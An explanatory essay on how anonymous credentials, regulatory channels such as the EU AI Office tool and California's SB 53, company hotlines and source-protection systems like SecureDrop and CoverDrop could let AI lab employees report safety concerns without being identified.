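# Anonymous credentials for AI lab employees who report safety concerns

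## What would an anonymous credential do for someone reporting from inside an AI lab?

An anonymous credential is a digitally signed statement about a person, for example that she works at a certain company, which she can prove to others without revealing who she is. The cryptographer David Chaum envisioned such credentials in 1985. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, and separately Stefan Brands, worked out how to build them in the early 2000s, but according to Slamanig's *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), they are still not widely deployed. The usual examples are everyday ones, such as proving that you are over 18 without giving your date of birth. A harder case is an AI company employee who wants to tell a regulator, a journalist or her colleagues about a safety problem without her employer finding out who reported it.

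Suppose a regulator receives an unsigned message alleging that an AI lab concealed a dangerous test result for its newest model. The writer may be an employee, a prankster or a competitor. The regulator could ask for a name, but a genuine employee has reason to fear what would happen if her employer learned it.

Posing as an insider has become easy. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* (Platformer, January 2026), the journalist Casey Newton describes a source who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company. The source sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge, then an 18-page technical document marked confidential, which at first fooled him. Newton checked the badge image for the watermark that Google's models embed and found that Gemini had generated it. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source broke off contact. *Snitches Get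 Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) had suggested that a source might send a journalist a photo of an ID card in a disappearing message, as a decent online equivalent of showing it in a pub. Such a photo now proves little, and a genuine, unblurred one gives the journalist the source's name.

The fear is also easy to understand. In October 2026, three people fired by OpenAI said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either account would worry a colleague who is considering a report,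 because a useful safety report nearly always contains sensitive information.

With an anonymous credential, the writer of the unsigned message could attach a proof that she works at the lab. The regulator would learn only that fact from checking the proof, and a hoaxer from outside the company could not produce it. This would give the regulator a better reason to start an investigation. It would still have to investigate as before, because the accusation might be false, since real employees can be mistaken or malicious.

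### The demand for a "verifiably anonymous process"

In AI, the request for something like this goes back to June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles, the second of which was to facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

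Six of the thirteen signed as "Anonymous", including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Readers have to trust the named signatories that those four people exist. Four proofs of employment would have confirmed it, if the scheme could also show that they came from four different people.

The letter doesn't describe the process, and the phrase can be read in several ways. "Verifiably" might mean that an employee can check for herself that the process hides her identity, or that the recipient can check that an anonymous writer is an employee. The wording also leaves unclear who should be kept from learning her identity. If a hotline records each caller's name but keeps it from management, the caller is anonymous to the board but not to the hotline's operator. "Facilitate" could mean anything from paying for an outside service to running the whole system on the company's own servers.

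This vagueness matters because of what the signatories offered in return. Under their fourth principle, once an "adequate" process for raising concerns anonymously exists, employees should use it before they go to the public. The letter does not name anyone to judge adequacy, so a company with a weak process would have a motive to call it adequate.

### An example lab and the basic terms

The example lab, an invented company, has 3,000 staff. Its safety department has 120 people, and its evaluations team, which tests new models, has 12. Five people opened the file with the concealed test result.

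| Group | People | What could narrow the search to this group |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | Proof that the writer works at the lab |
| Safety department | 120 | Familiarity with internal safety reviews |
| Evaluations team | 12 | Details of how the team ran the test |
| People who opened the result | 5 | A figure that appears only in that file |

The issuer signs the credential. At the example lab, this could be the personnel department, which already knows who works there. The holder keeps the credential and could be an analyst on the evaluations team who stores it on her own phone. The verifier, here the regulator, checks it. Each act of proving is called a presentation, such as when the analyst attaches a proof of employment to her message. Her credential may contain her name, department and team, but she chooses what to reveal. An ordinary digital certificate, as Slamanig points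 out, discloses everything written in it every time she uses it.

Anonymity means that an observer cannot pick out the person who acted from the group of people who might have, called the anonymity set. Both definitions come from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), which stresses that anonymity always depends on what the observer knows. If the analyst proves only that she works at the lab and quotes a figure from the test, the regulator can narrow the sender down to 3,000 people. Her employer can compare the same message with its access log and narrow the set to five. The paper also assumes that observers forget nothing, so the set can shrink but never grow, even if the lab hires 500 people after the report arrives.

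Confidentiality differs from anonymity in that the recipient knows the reporter's identity, or could learn it, and promises not to disclose it. If the analyst gives her name to a caseworker at the regulator who agrees to keep it out of the file, her report is confidential, but she is not anonymous to the caseworker. That may suit both of them, since the caseworker can judge the person as well as the message, but the caseworker could later be forced to reveal her name. Nora Trapp, describing work that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab did in 2025 with Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, gives the example of a journalist forced by a subpoena to reveal a source. Anonymity avoids this risk because the recipient never learns the reporter's name.

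The analyst also has to decide how much to prove. Proving "I am on the evaluations team" would impress the regulator far more than proving "I work at the lab", but that proof alone would cut her anonymity set from 3,000 people to 12.

### What a credential should keep unlinkable

Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether two events involve the same person. Pfitzmann and Hansen express it as a probability. If twelve people could each have sent either of two messages, the messages are unlinkable when the observer still puts the chance that one person sent both at close to one in twelve. Several pairs of events matter at the example lab, and a scheme can make one pair unlinkable while leaving another linkable.

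The company's personnel department signs the analyst's credential in March, and she presents it to the regulator in June. Even if the regulator attaches the presentation to a formal complaint and the company gets a copy, the company should be unable to match that copy to the signature it made in March.

Two reports by the same person can also give her away if someone can link them. Suppose that the analyst writes again in September, about a safety review that her department skipped. Many people in the department could have written the second report, and a different group could have written the first, but anyone who can tell that both came from one person need only consider those who knew about both. Her presentations of the credential should therefore be unlinkable by default. Sometimes she will want the regulator to know that her second message continues her first, and Slamanig notes that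 a holder can deliberately set up a pseudonym with one verifier for this purpose.

The most demanding requirement is to protect the reporter even if the issuer and the verifier collude by comparing their records to trace the report to the person. Slamanig calls this protection stronger than the other kinds and also more realistic. A court order or a data breach would bring the records together even if no official were corrupt. If the analyst had proved her employment by signing in through her company account, collusion would identify her immediately, because the company's server approves each such login and the website receives an identifier for the user. With a sound anonymous credential scheme, the two parties cannot match their records mathematically.

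Whoever issues the credentials and receives the reports may still be able to match a report to a credential request by its timing. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes a design for anonymous access tokens, which websites first used to sort ordinary visitors from abusive traffic. The design is meant to prevent anyone from linking a token's issue to its use, even when the website and the issuer collaborate. But when one organisation does both jobs, users are required to separate the two steps, either in time or by hiding their network address. If the analyst requests a credential at ten o'clock, the report arrives at half past, and nobody else at the lab requested one that week, the timestamps are enough to identify her.

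Even perfect unlinkability hides a person only among those who could have made the same presentation, known as the anonymity set. Davidson and colleagues compare a set of two people with one of about four billion. The formal guarantee is the same for both, but a random guess is right half the time in the set of two.

### The employer as adversary

The analyst's most likely opponent is her own employer, who starts out knowing far more than the stranger watching a network described in much writing on anonymity. The example lab has a list of all its staff and a chart of who works with whom, and its servers record who opened which file. It may have issued the credentials itself, and it is the first to hear when the regulator opens an investigation.

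Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found a similar pattern in case studies published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of the cases only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known the information, so the researchers concluded that anonymity technology would not help much. The charity's published cases may not be typical, but a test result that five people have opened fits the pattern well.

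Employers can also automate the search. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company into a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and to staff Slack and email messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method works without breaking any cryptography, and for the example lab's test result it would return a list of five names.

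### Where identity can leak

An employer like this can identify the analyst through the credential, the connection, the content of the report, or the recipient's reaction.

A dishonest issuer can mark credentials to identify their holders. Davidson and colleagues describe how an issuer could track one person by adding a hidden bit to every token, set to 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. Signing with different keys for different people has the same effect. Twelve bits, or 4,096 keys, would be enough to give each of the example lab's 3,000 staff a unique number. To prevent this, every holder must be able to confirm that she received the same kind of credential, under the same key, as everybody else.

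Her connection to the recipient also leaves traces. Slamanig's analysis assumes that some other tool hides them perfectly. Trapp notes that a company can generally see which websites people visit from its network, as well as any confirmation link a reporting service sends to a work email address. Tor, software that relays traffic through several computers to conceal its origin, hides which site a person visits, but few of her coworkers are likely to be using it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues warn that using Tor can therefore severely shrink her anonymity set against anyone who monitors her network activity. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) describes AdLeaks, a system meant to conceal that a whistleblower is present at all. Its designers would rather lose a disclosure than compromise its sender, but they assumed that the adversary does not control the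 user's computer. An employer controls the laptops it issues, so the analyst would need a device of her own.

The content of the analyst's report can also identify her. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of their terminology that an attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption is reasonable for studying networks, but it leaves out her main difficulty. The regulator needs specifics to act, and only a few people knew them. If she gives the exact test score, anyone with the access log can narrow the source to five people, however little her credential revealed.

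An employer may be able to identify who reported a concern without reading the report. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who keeps every report secret, so that the organisation sees only that an audit has begun. If few employees had the relevant information, the audit itself can point to the person who reported. They observe that whistleblowing rules typically require a confidential reporting channel but give no formal guarantee about what an organisation may infer from the auditor's later actions. At the example lab, a regulator who asked for the concealed file by name a week after the analyst wrote would expose her in this way. Asking for the records of every model test that year would reveal less, but the regulator would have far more to read before finding the relevant one.

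## Which reporting channels are open to AI lab staff today?

As of December 2026, an AI lab employee can report a safety concern to the EU's AI Office, California's Attorney General, her company's hotline or a journalist. Several of these accept anonymous reports, but none appears to ask for an anonymous credential or any other cryptographic proof that the sender works at the lab. Her legal protection depends on where she works and what she reports, and in California it can also depend on her job description.

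### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025, the EU AI Office launched an online reporting tool. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the tool was the world's first reporting channel specifically for AI professionals. AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative), a nonprofit that supports lab insiders, had advised the Office on the tool's policies, so its assessment isn't wholly independent.

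The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The analyst at the example lab could write in any official EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to follow the progress of her report and answer questions, all without giving her name.

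AIWI found that three staff members receive all the reports. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to tell the reporter the result of its investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI thought these commitments looked promising but could not verify them in practice.

An employee would have to choose the right form, because the AI Office runs a complaints tool as well as a whistleblower tool. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that any person or organisation can use the complaints tool. Complaints are not anonymous, since the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires identification and contact details.

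The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, sets minimum protections for people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. Its Article 16 matters a great deal to someone in a small team. Under that article, a recipient may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports unless she explicitly consents. The ban also covers any other information from which her identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced", so crossing out the analyst's name would not be enough. An official who sent the example lab a copy of her report with the exact test score still in it would probably have broken the rule, since only five people had opened that file.

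As an exception to confidentiality, an authority may disclose the whistleblower's identity when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, for example to protect an accused person's right to a defence. It must normally warn her first. The Directive imposes these duties on companies and national authorities. AIWI reports that the AI Office voluntarily adopted the same confidentiality standard.

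The tool opened before the legal protection against retaliation began. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed some other parts of the Act, including most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the changes left Article 87 and its start date alone. On paper, the protection began as planned, but the Directive works through each country's own legislation, and some member states might lag behind, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

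Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in the United States. AI workers there can use the EU AI Office's reporting tool, but the Office has no power to protect them from retaliation, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. AIWI adds that the EU protections cover people whose contracts fall under EU law. An American employee might get protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, if her information showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure. Unless she did, she would be relying on her anonymity and the AI Office's discretion.

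### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. In January 2026, LawAI thought OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests. Other companies may have met them since by training newer and larger models.

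California law requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information" (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). The information must indicate a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The company must then give "a monthly update to the person who made the disclosure" on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter", but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

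To send the monthly update, the company needs a way to reach a person whose name it does not have. The statute leaves the rest of the design open. The 2024 open letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous process", but California did not require the anonymity to be verifiable. LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explain what makes a process reasonable, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, although their duty is to the company and not to the reporter. The Act also does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

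#### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 reserves some of its protections for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property. A court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition of covered employees. A broad reading includes everyone who works on information security, and LawAI thinks the group could be a substantial share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

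The narrow reading would also reduce anonymity. Suppose the example lab lets only covered employees use its anonymous channel. If it counts the safety department as covered, whoever receives a report knows before reading it that it came from one of 120 people instead of 3,000. If it counts only the evaluations team, the group shrinks to 12. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify reporters, especially if they limit the channel in this way. An anonymous credential would not solve this, because proving that the reporter is a covered employee would shrink the group just as much.

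The definition doesn't cover contractors, even though labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they count as employees.

An older California law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of the law, and this now includes violations of SB 53. If the example lab had published a materially false statement about its model's risk, anyone on its staff could report that to the authorities with protection. If the lab had broken no law, only a covered employee would be protected, and only for reporting a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident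 must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

#### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation, which roughly means that she honestly believes it. To be protected from retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it, which roughly means that the facts she had would justify the belief.

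Suppose the analyst reports an alarming score in good faith and uses the channel properly, but she has misread how the team set up the test. If the company identified and fired her, it could argue that a competent analyst would have checked the setup first. If a court agreed, she would have no claim under SB 53's anti-retaliation section, as LawAI explains. This is unfortunate because an internal channel is well suited to early, uncertain concerns, which a colleague could clear up in an afternoon. Anonymity may be the only protection for someone who reports such a concern.

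#### Reporting outside the company

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it doesn't explicitly protect those who go to the public, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI also criticises the Act for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in these outside channels. An older section of the Labor Code requires officials to keep the identity of callers to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline confidential, but only during their initial review, which is much less protection than the EU's reporting inbox in Brussels offers.

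The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions, which is trivial for a business with revenue in the hundreds of millions. A lawsuit by an employee could cost the company far more, but she must file it under her own name.

### Other American laws and bills

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some respects. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects people who report a danger to public health or safety, even if no law was broken and only one person is at risk of significant harm. In Illinois, HB 3506 would protect disclosures by AI employees in much the same way as SB 53, but LawAI lists it and a similar Colorado bill only as proposed legislation.

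Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* judged that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon, since the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. Congress had still not enacted the bill in late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI also warns that under existing law on financial whistleblowers, employees who raise a problem internally first, as their employers would prefer, can end up with less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in the Digital Realty case that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law in that area, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and never go to the SEC.

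### What the labs offer their own staff

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The hotline, called the Integrity Line, is open 24 hours a day, according to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*. In October 2024 the company became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by January 2026 it had expanded the document from 3 pages to 13. The new version lists AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as gaps in adversarial testing. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

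AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but found omissions. The policy does not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or to its quarterly reports to directors, though the company may provide both in practice. Only the appendix for EU countries requires the company to get a reporter's consent before it shares information about her identity. For concerns under SB 53, the policy doesn't limit the anonymous channel to particular employees. AIWI takes this as a sign that OpenAI counts all its employees as covered. If so, the mere use of the channel doesn't narrow down who the reporter is.

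Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Separate documents cover other misconduct, and these were not public when AIWI reviewed the policy. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Using an outside provider can keep connection records off the employer's servers, but the reporter has to trust the provider and cannot check what it passes on.

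The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, scored company policies in November 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own. The table combines some of these scores, out of 10, with AIWI's January 2026 findings on which companies had published their policies.

| Company | Policy published by January 2026? | Overall score, November 2025 | Score for reporting channels, access and coverage |
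|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Partly | 4.7 | 7 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 3 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai an overall score of zero and gave Alibaba 0.5. These scores rate the companies' policies, and staff may be afraid to use even a good policy.

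There is some evidence of such fear. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically be told if an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Another insider, in an anonymous survey, expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as dismissal. AIWI chose these remarks to support a campaign for companies to publish their policies, and does not say how many people share these views. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name the company.

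### How recipients decide whether a reporter is an insider

A company that runs its own hotline can manage without proof of employment, because it advertises the line to its staff and investigators can compare reports with internal files. The AI Office starts with no such files. The European Commission limits the tool to people with a professional connection to a provider but doesn't mention checking for that connection. The AI Office's staff presumably have to judge a report by its content, its attachments and the writer's answers to their questions. Attachments have become easy to forge, as the Platformer hoax showed, and answers full of inside detail can reveal a genuine reporter's identity.

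Journalists often verify a source by learning who the person is. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, according to its newsletter. Some of the journalists may well have known the insiders' names, which would make those reports confidential rather than strictly anonymous. Some support groups, including Psst, offer other arrangements.

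AIWI faces the same difficulty in its own research. It is running an anonymous survey of employees at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, with approval from an ethics board at Coventry University. Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI says it will recruit people through "verified entry points" and ask seemingly trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It also plans to look for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire and remove responses that contradict themselves. AIWI plans to publish a report on the findings, but the insiders' remarks it has released so far come without statistics.

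These checks seem to conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey's page, but says in the survey's FAQ that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may cover only network addresses and similar data. Still, without proof of employment, AIWI has to monitor respondents more closely than it otherwise would. With an anonymous credential, each respondent could prove that she worked at one of the six companies, and a suitable design could also stop her from answering twice.

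### Anonymity compared with confidentiality

The best evidence on what happens to people who report comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of them. The sources did not always show whether retaliation had occurred, so the low end of the range counts none of the unclear cases as retaliation and the high end counts all of them. Employers unjustly dismissed the whistleblower in 20 to 30% of cases.

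Only four of the 30 people, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. The 13% figure may understate how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker warn that their sample favours famous cases, and people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. The sample also contains only people whose reports succeeded. It may overstate the retaliation rate, since reports that a company dealt with quietly, and for which nobody suffered, rarely make a list of notable whistleblowers. Four anonymous cases are also too few to show whether anonymity reduces retaliation.

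AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous. Three-quarters of award recipients in the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, according to the programme's 2021 report, which AIWI quotes.

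#### Proving retaliation

Reporting anonymously can prevent retaliation, but it makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her. This is difficult if she reported anonymously, because the company can say it did not know who wrote the report. If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway.

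Suppose the example lab dismisses the analyst three months after her anonymous report, and her manager says he didn't know she was involved. She would need evidence that someone suspected her, such as a record that the security team had searched the access log for the test file, and she might get this only after months in court. If she had emailed the concern to her manager, the email would show what the company knew and when. This is why some people choose to report openly. Beri and Baker mention that making one's identity public can deter retaliation by making it more obvious.

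If an employee reports confidentially to a regulator, her employer can still deny knowing about the report, but the regulator can confirm that she made it and when. An employee who reported anonymously would have to prove that she wrote the report. The login to her inbox at the AI Office could serve as evidence, if she had risked keeping it.

EU law is more helpful to employees who report anonymously, because the Whistleblower Directive protects them if they are later identified. To use this protection in court, an employee must be willing to come forward and show that she made the report and then suffered harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other, justified grounds.

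#### Following up a report

Investigators nearly always have questions. They can telephone a named reporter, but they can reach an anonymous one only if the channel has a two-way inbox and she returns to check it. Each visit gives her employer another chance to notice. NAVEX, which publishes yearly statistics from the hotlines it runs, has regularly found that companies substantiate a larger share of named reports than of anonymous ones. Unanswered questions may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in who chooses to stay anonymous and what they report. The statistics therefore don't show how much an employee would strengthen her own report by giving her name.

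The recipient's workload makes the problem worse. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. They cite estimates that the programme had only 30 to 50 staff to review tens of thousands of tips a year. An office that busy has to choose quickly which reports to examine closely, and it can easily set aside an unsigned message from someone who may not work at the company. Proof of employment could give the analyst's report higher priority, but she would still need a safe way to receive and answer investigators' questions.

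## How do source-protection systems deal with a source they cannot name?

News organisations have had software for questioning anonymous sources since May 2013, when The New Yorker launched the first version of what is now SecureDrop. Over 60 news outlets use the system, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which maintains it. SecureDrop can recognise a returning source without identifying her, but it can't verify that she works where she says she does.

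### Logging in with a codename

Suppose the analyst at the example lab wants to tell a newspaper about the concealed test result. She opens Tor Browser on her own laptop and goes to the newspaper's SecureDrop address, which works only over Tor, so the server never sees her network address. The site shows her a codename of seven random words, which she will need to log back in. According to SecureDrop's *How To Submit*, she should memorise it and destroy any written copy.

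She can then type a message or upload a file of up to 500 MB, which the server encrypts. A journalist downloads it, carries it on a USB stick to a laptop that never connects to the internet, and decrypts it there. He can also remove ordinary metadata on that laptop, though a hidden mark in the file might still identify her copy. If he has questions, he leaves a reply, and a few days later she enters the same seven words to read and answer it.

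The source's codename is both her username and her password, as the SecureDrop developer Cory Myers explained in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025). Each word comes from a list of about seven thousand, which gives roughly 8 × 10²⁶ possible codenames, far too many to guess.

SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, lists what the server keeps. The server stores a hash of each codename, which is a scrambled value that it can compare with a later login but cannot easily reverse. It also stores an encryption key for each source, locked with her codename as the passphrase. A thief who copied the disk would get only encrypted messages, not the codenames. Someone who secretly controlled the server while a source was using it would get her codename and her message in readable form. Newsrooms have to keep the server on their own premises partly for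 this reason, and partly so that the authorities must serve any legal order on the newspaper, which can challenge it, rather than on a hosting company.

GlobaLeaks, free software that companies and public bodies use to run their own reporting sites, works in much the same way. It gives the source a 16-digit receipt instead of a seven-word codename, and she enters the number to return to her report. In both systems, anyone who has the codename or receipt can act as the source. A colleague who found the analyst's SecureDrop codename could read any replies she had not deleted and pose as her when writing to the journalist.

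### Proving continuity but not employment

A codename proves that a returning source is the same person who wrote before. Anyone can get one, including a hoaxer, so the journalist still has to find out whether the source is an insider.

*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with five reporters and editors at The Guardian. A source may be anonymous at first, but seldom stays completely anonymous to the journalist as an investigation proceeds. If she makes claims about her employer, the journalist may need to confirm that she works there. All five interviewees preferred to build trust by meeting sources in person. This is a small sample from one newspaper, but their account fits the Platformer case, in which asking for a name exposed the hoaxer. Once the analyst has met the journalist, her report is still confidential, but she is no longer anonymous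 to him.

Many sources never get a reply, because their first message gives the newsroom no reason to send one. Guardian staff complained of messages such as "I know about a major corruption story", which don't show whether the sender is worth speaking to.

### Hiding that contact took place

An employer may be able to identify a source by seeing that an employee contacted a newspaper, even without reading her message. Tor hides which site she visits. CoverDrop, a system built into The Guardian's mobile app, hides her message among traffic from other readers' phones. AdLeaks, a 2013 prototype, was designed to use web advertisements for the same purpose.

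| System | What an observer of her connection sees | Crowd she hides in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop over Tor | That she is using Tor, but not which site | People under suspicion who also use Tor | About a day's delay per message |
| CoverDrop | A news app sending its usual traffic | People with the app | Short texts only, with replies fetched at most once a day |
| AdLeaks | A browser loading an advertisement | Visitors to pages that carry the advertisements | About three weeks to send a 2 MB file |

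#### Tor

Tor has users all over the world, but few of them are suspects in any particular leak. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which one of 67 civil servants must have leaked a government document. An intelligence agency that monitors the network could check which of the 67 had downloaded Tor. At the example lab, if only one of the five people who opened the test result had used Tor on the office network that week, she would be the obvious suspect.

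SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* warns that network logs can reveal a source's use of Tor long after the session. It advises sources to avoid their employer's network and equipment, as well as their home connection. For the most sensitive disclosures, it suggests buying a new computer with cash and using it in a busy café they don't normally visit.

This advice would probably hide the analyst's connection from an AI lab, which can monitor its own network and laptops but not a café's wifi. SecureDrop's threat model likewise assumes that a large corporation has only limited ability to capture network traffic. The civil servants' opponent is much stronger, since it can watch the whole network.

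The delay comes mostly from the journalists' side. Journalists at a 2019 London workshop that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues organised estimated it at about a day, because someone has to move each message by hand to the offline laptop. A conversation with five questions and five answers could therefore take more than a week.

#### CoverDrop

Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed CoverDrop with The Guardian, which first deployed it in April 2025. The newspaper launched it publicly that June as Secure Messaging, according to the university. In March 2026, Hackaday described it as part of every copy of the Guardian app.

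Each time a reader leaves the app, the app schedules two encrypted messages and sends them after a random delay that typically averages ten minutes. Nearly all are dummies. If the analyst has written to a journalist, her message replaces a dummy of the same size. Her phone encrypts the message for the journalist and then encrypts the result again for the CoverNode, a server in The Guardian's offices.

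The CoverNode removes the outer layer, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It publishes them in a batch, adding new dummies so that every batch is the same size. Each participating journalist's computer downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those meant for that journalist. Replies travel back to readers' phones in the same way.

CoverDrop also differs from SecureDrop in letting a journalist recognise a returning source without an account on a server. The analyst's phone generates a key pair and includes the public key in her messages, so the journalist can tell they come from the same source. Her phone stores the keys and the conversation in an encrypted file, which she opens with a passphrase. Every reader's app creates a file of the same size, so someone who seized her phone could not tell from the file whether she had ever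 used it. On phones with a suitable security chip, a three-word passphrase is enough, because the chip limits an attacker to about one guess per second and trying every combination would take some 14,000 years.

Someone who secretly copied the file twice could still compare the copies and see that it had changed, and spyware that records the screen could capture the conversation, so the analyst should not use a phone that her employer manages. She also can't send documents, and her text must fit into 512 bytes after compression, which usually allows a little over 800 characters.

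The Guardian's app had more than five million installs from Google's app store when Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues surveyed newspapers. The relevant crowd is again much smaller, because an employer that guessed a story had reached The Guardian through the app would want to know which of its five suspects had it on their phones. The employer might have no way to find out, and having a newspaper's app is far less suspicious than using Tor.

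This protection requires the analyst to trust the newspaper. Her phone contacts The Guardian's systems directly, without Tor, and anyone who obtained the CoverNode's keys could separate real messages from dummies and identify the phones that sent them. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that a future version could route messages through servers at several news organisations, so that sources would not have to trust any one of them as much.

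#### AdLeaks

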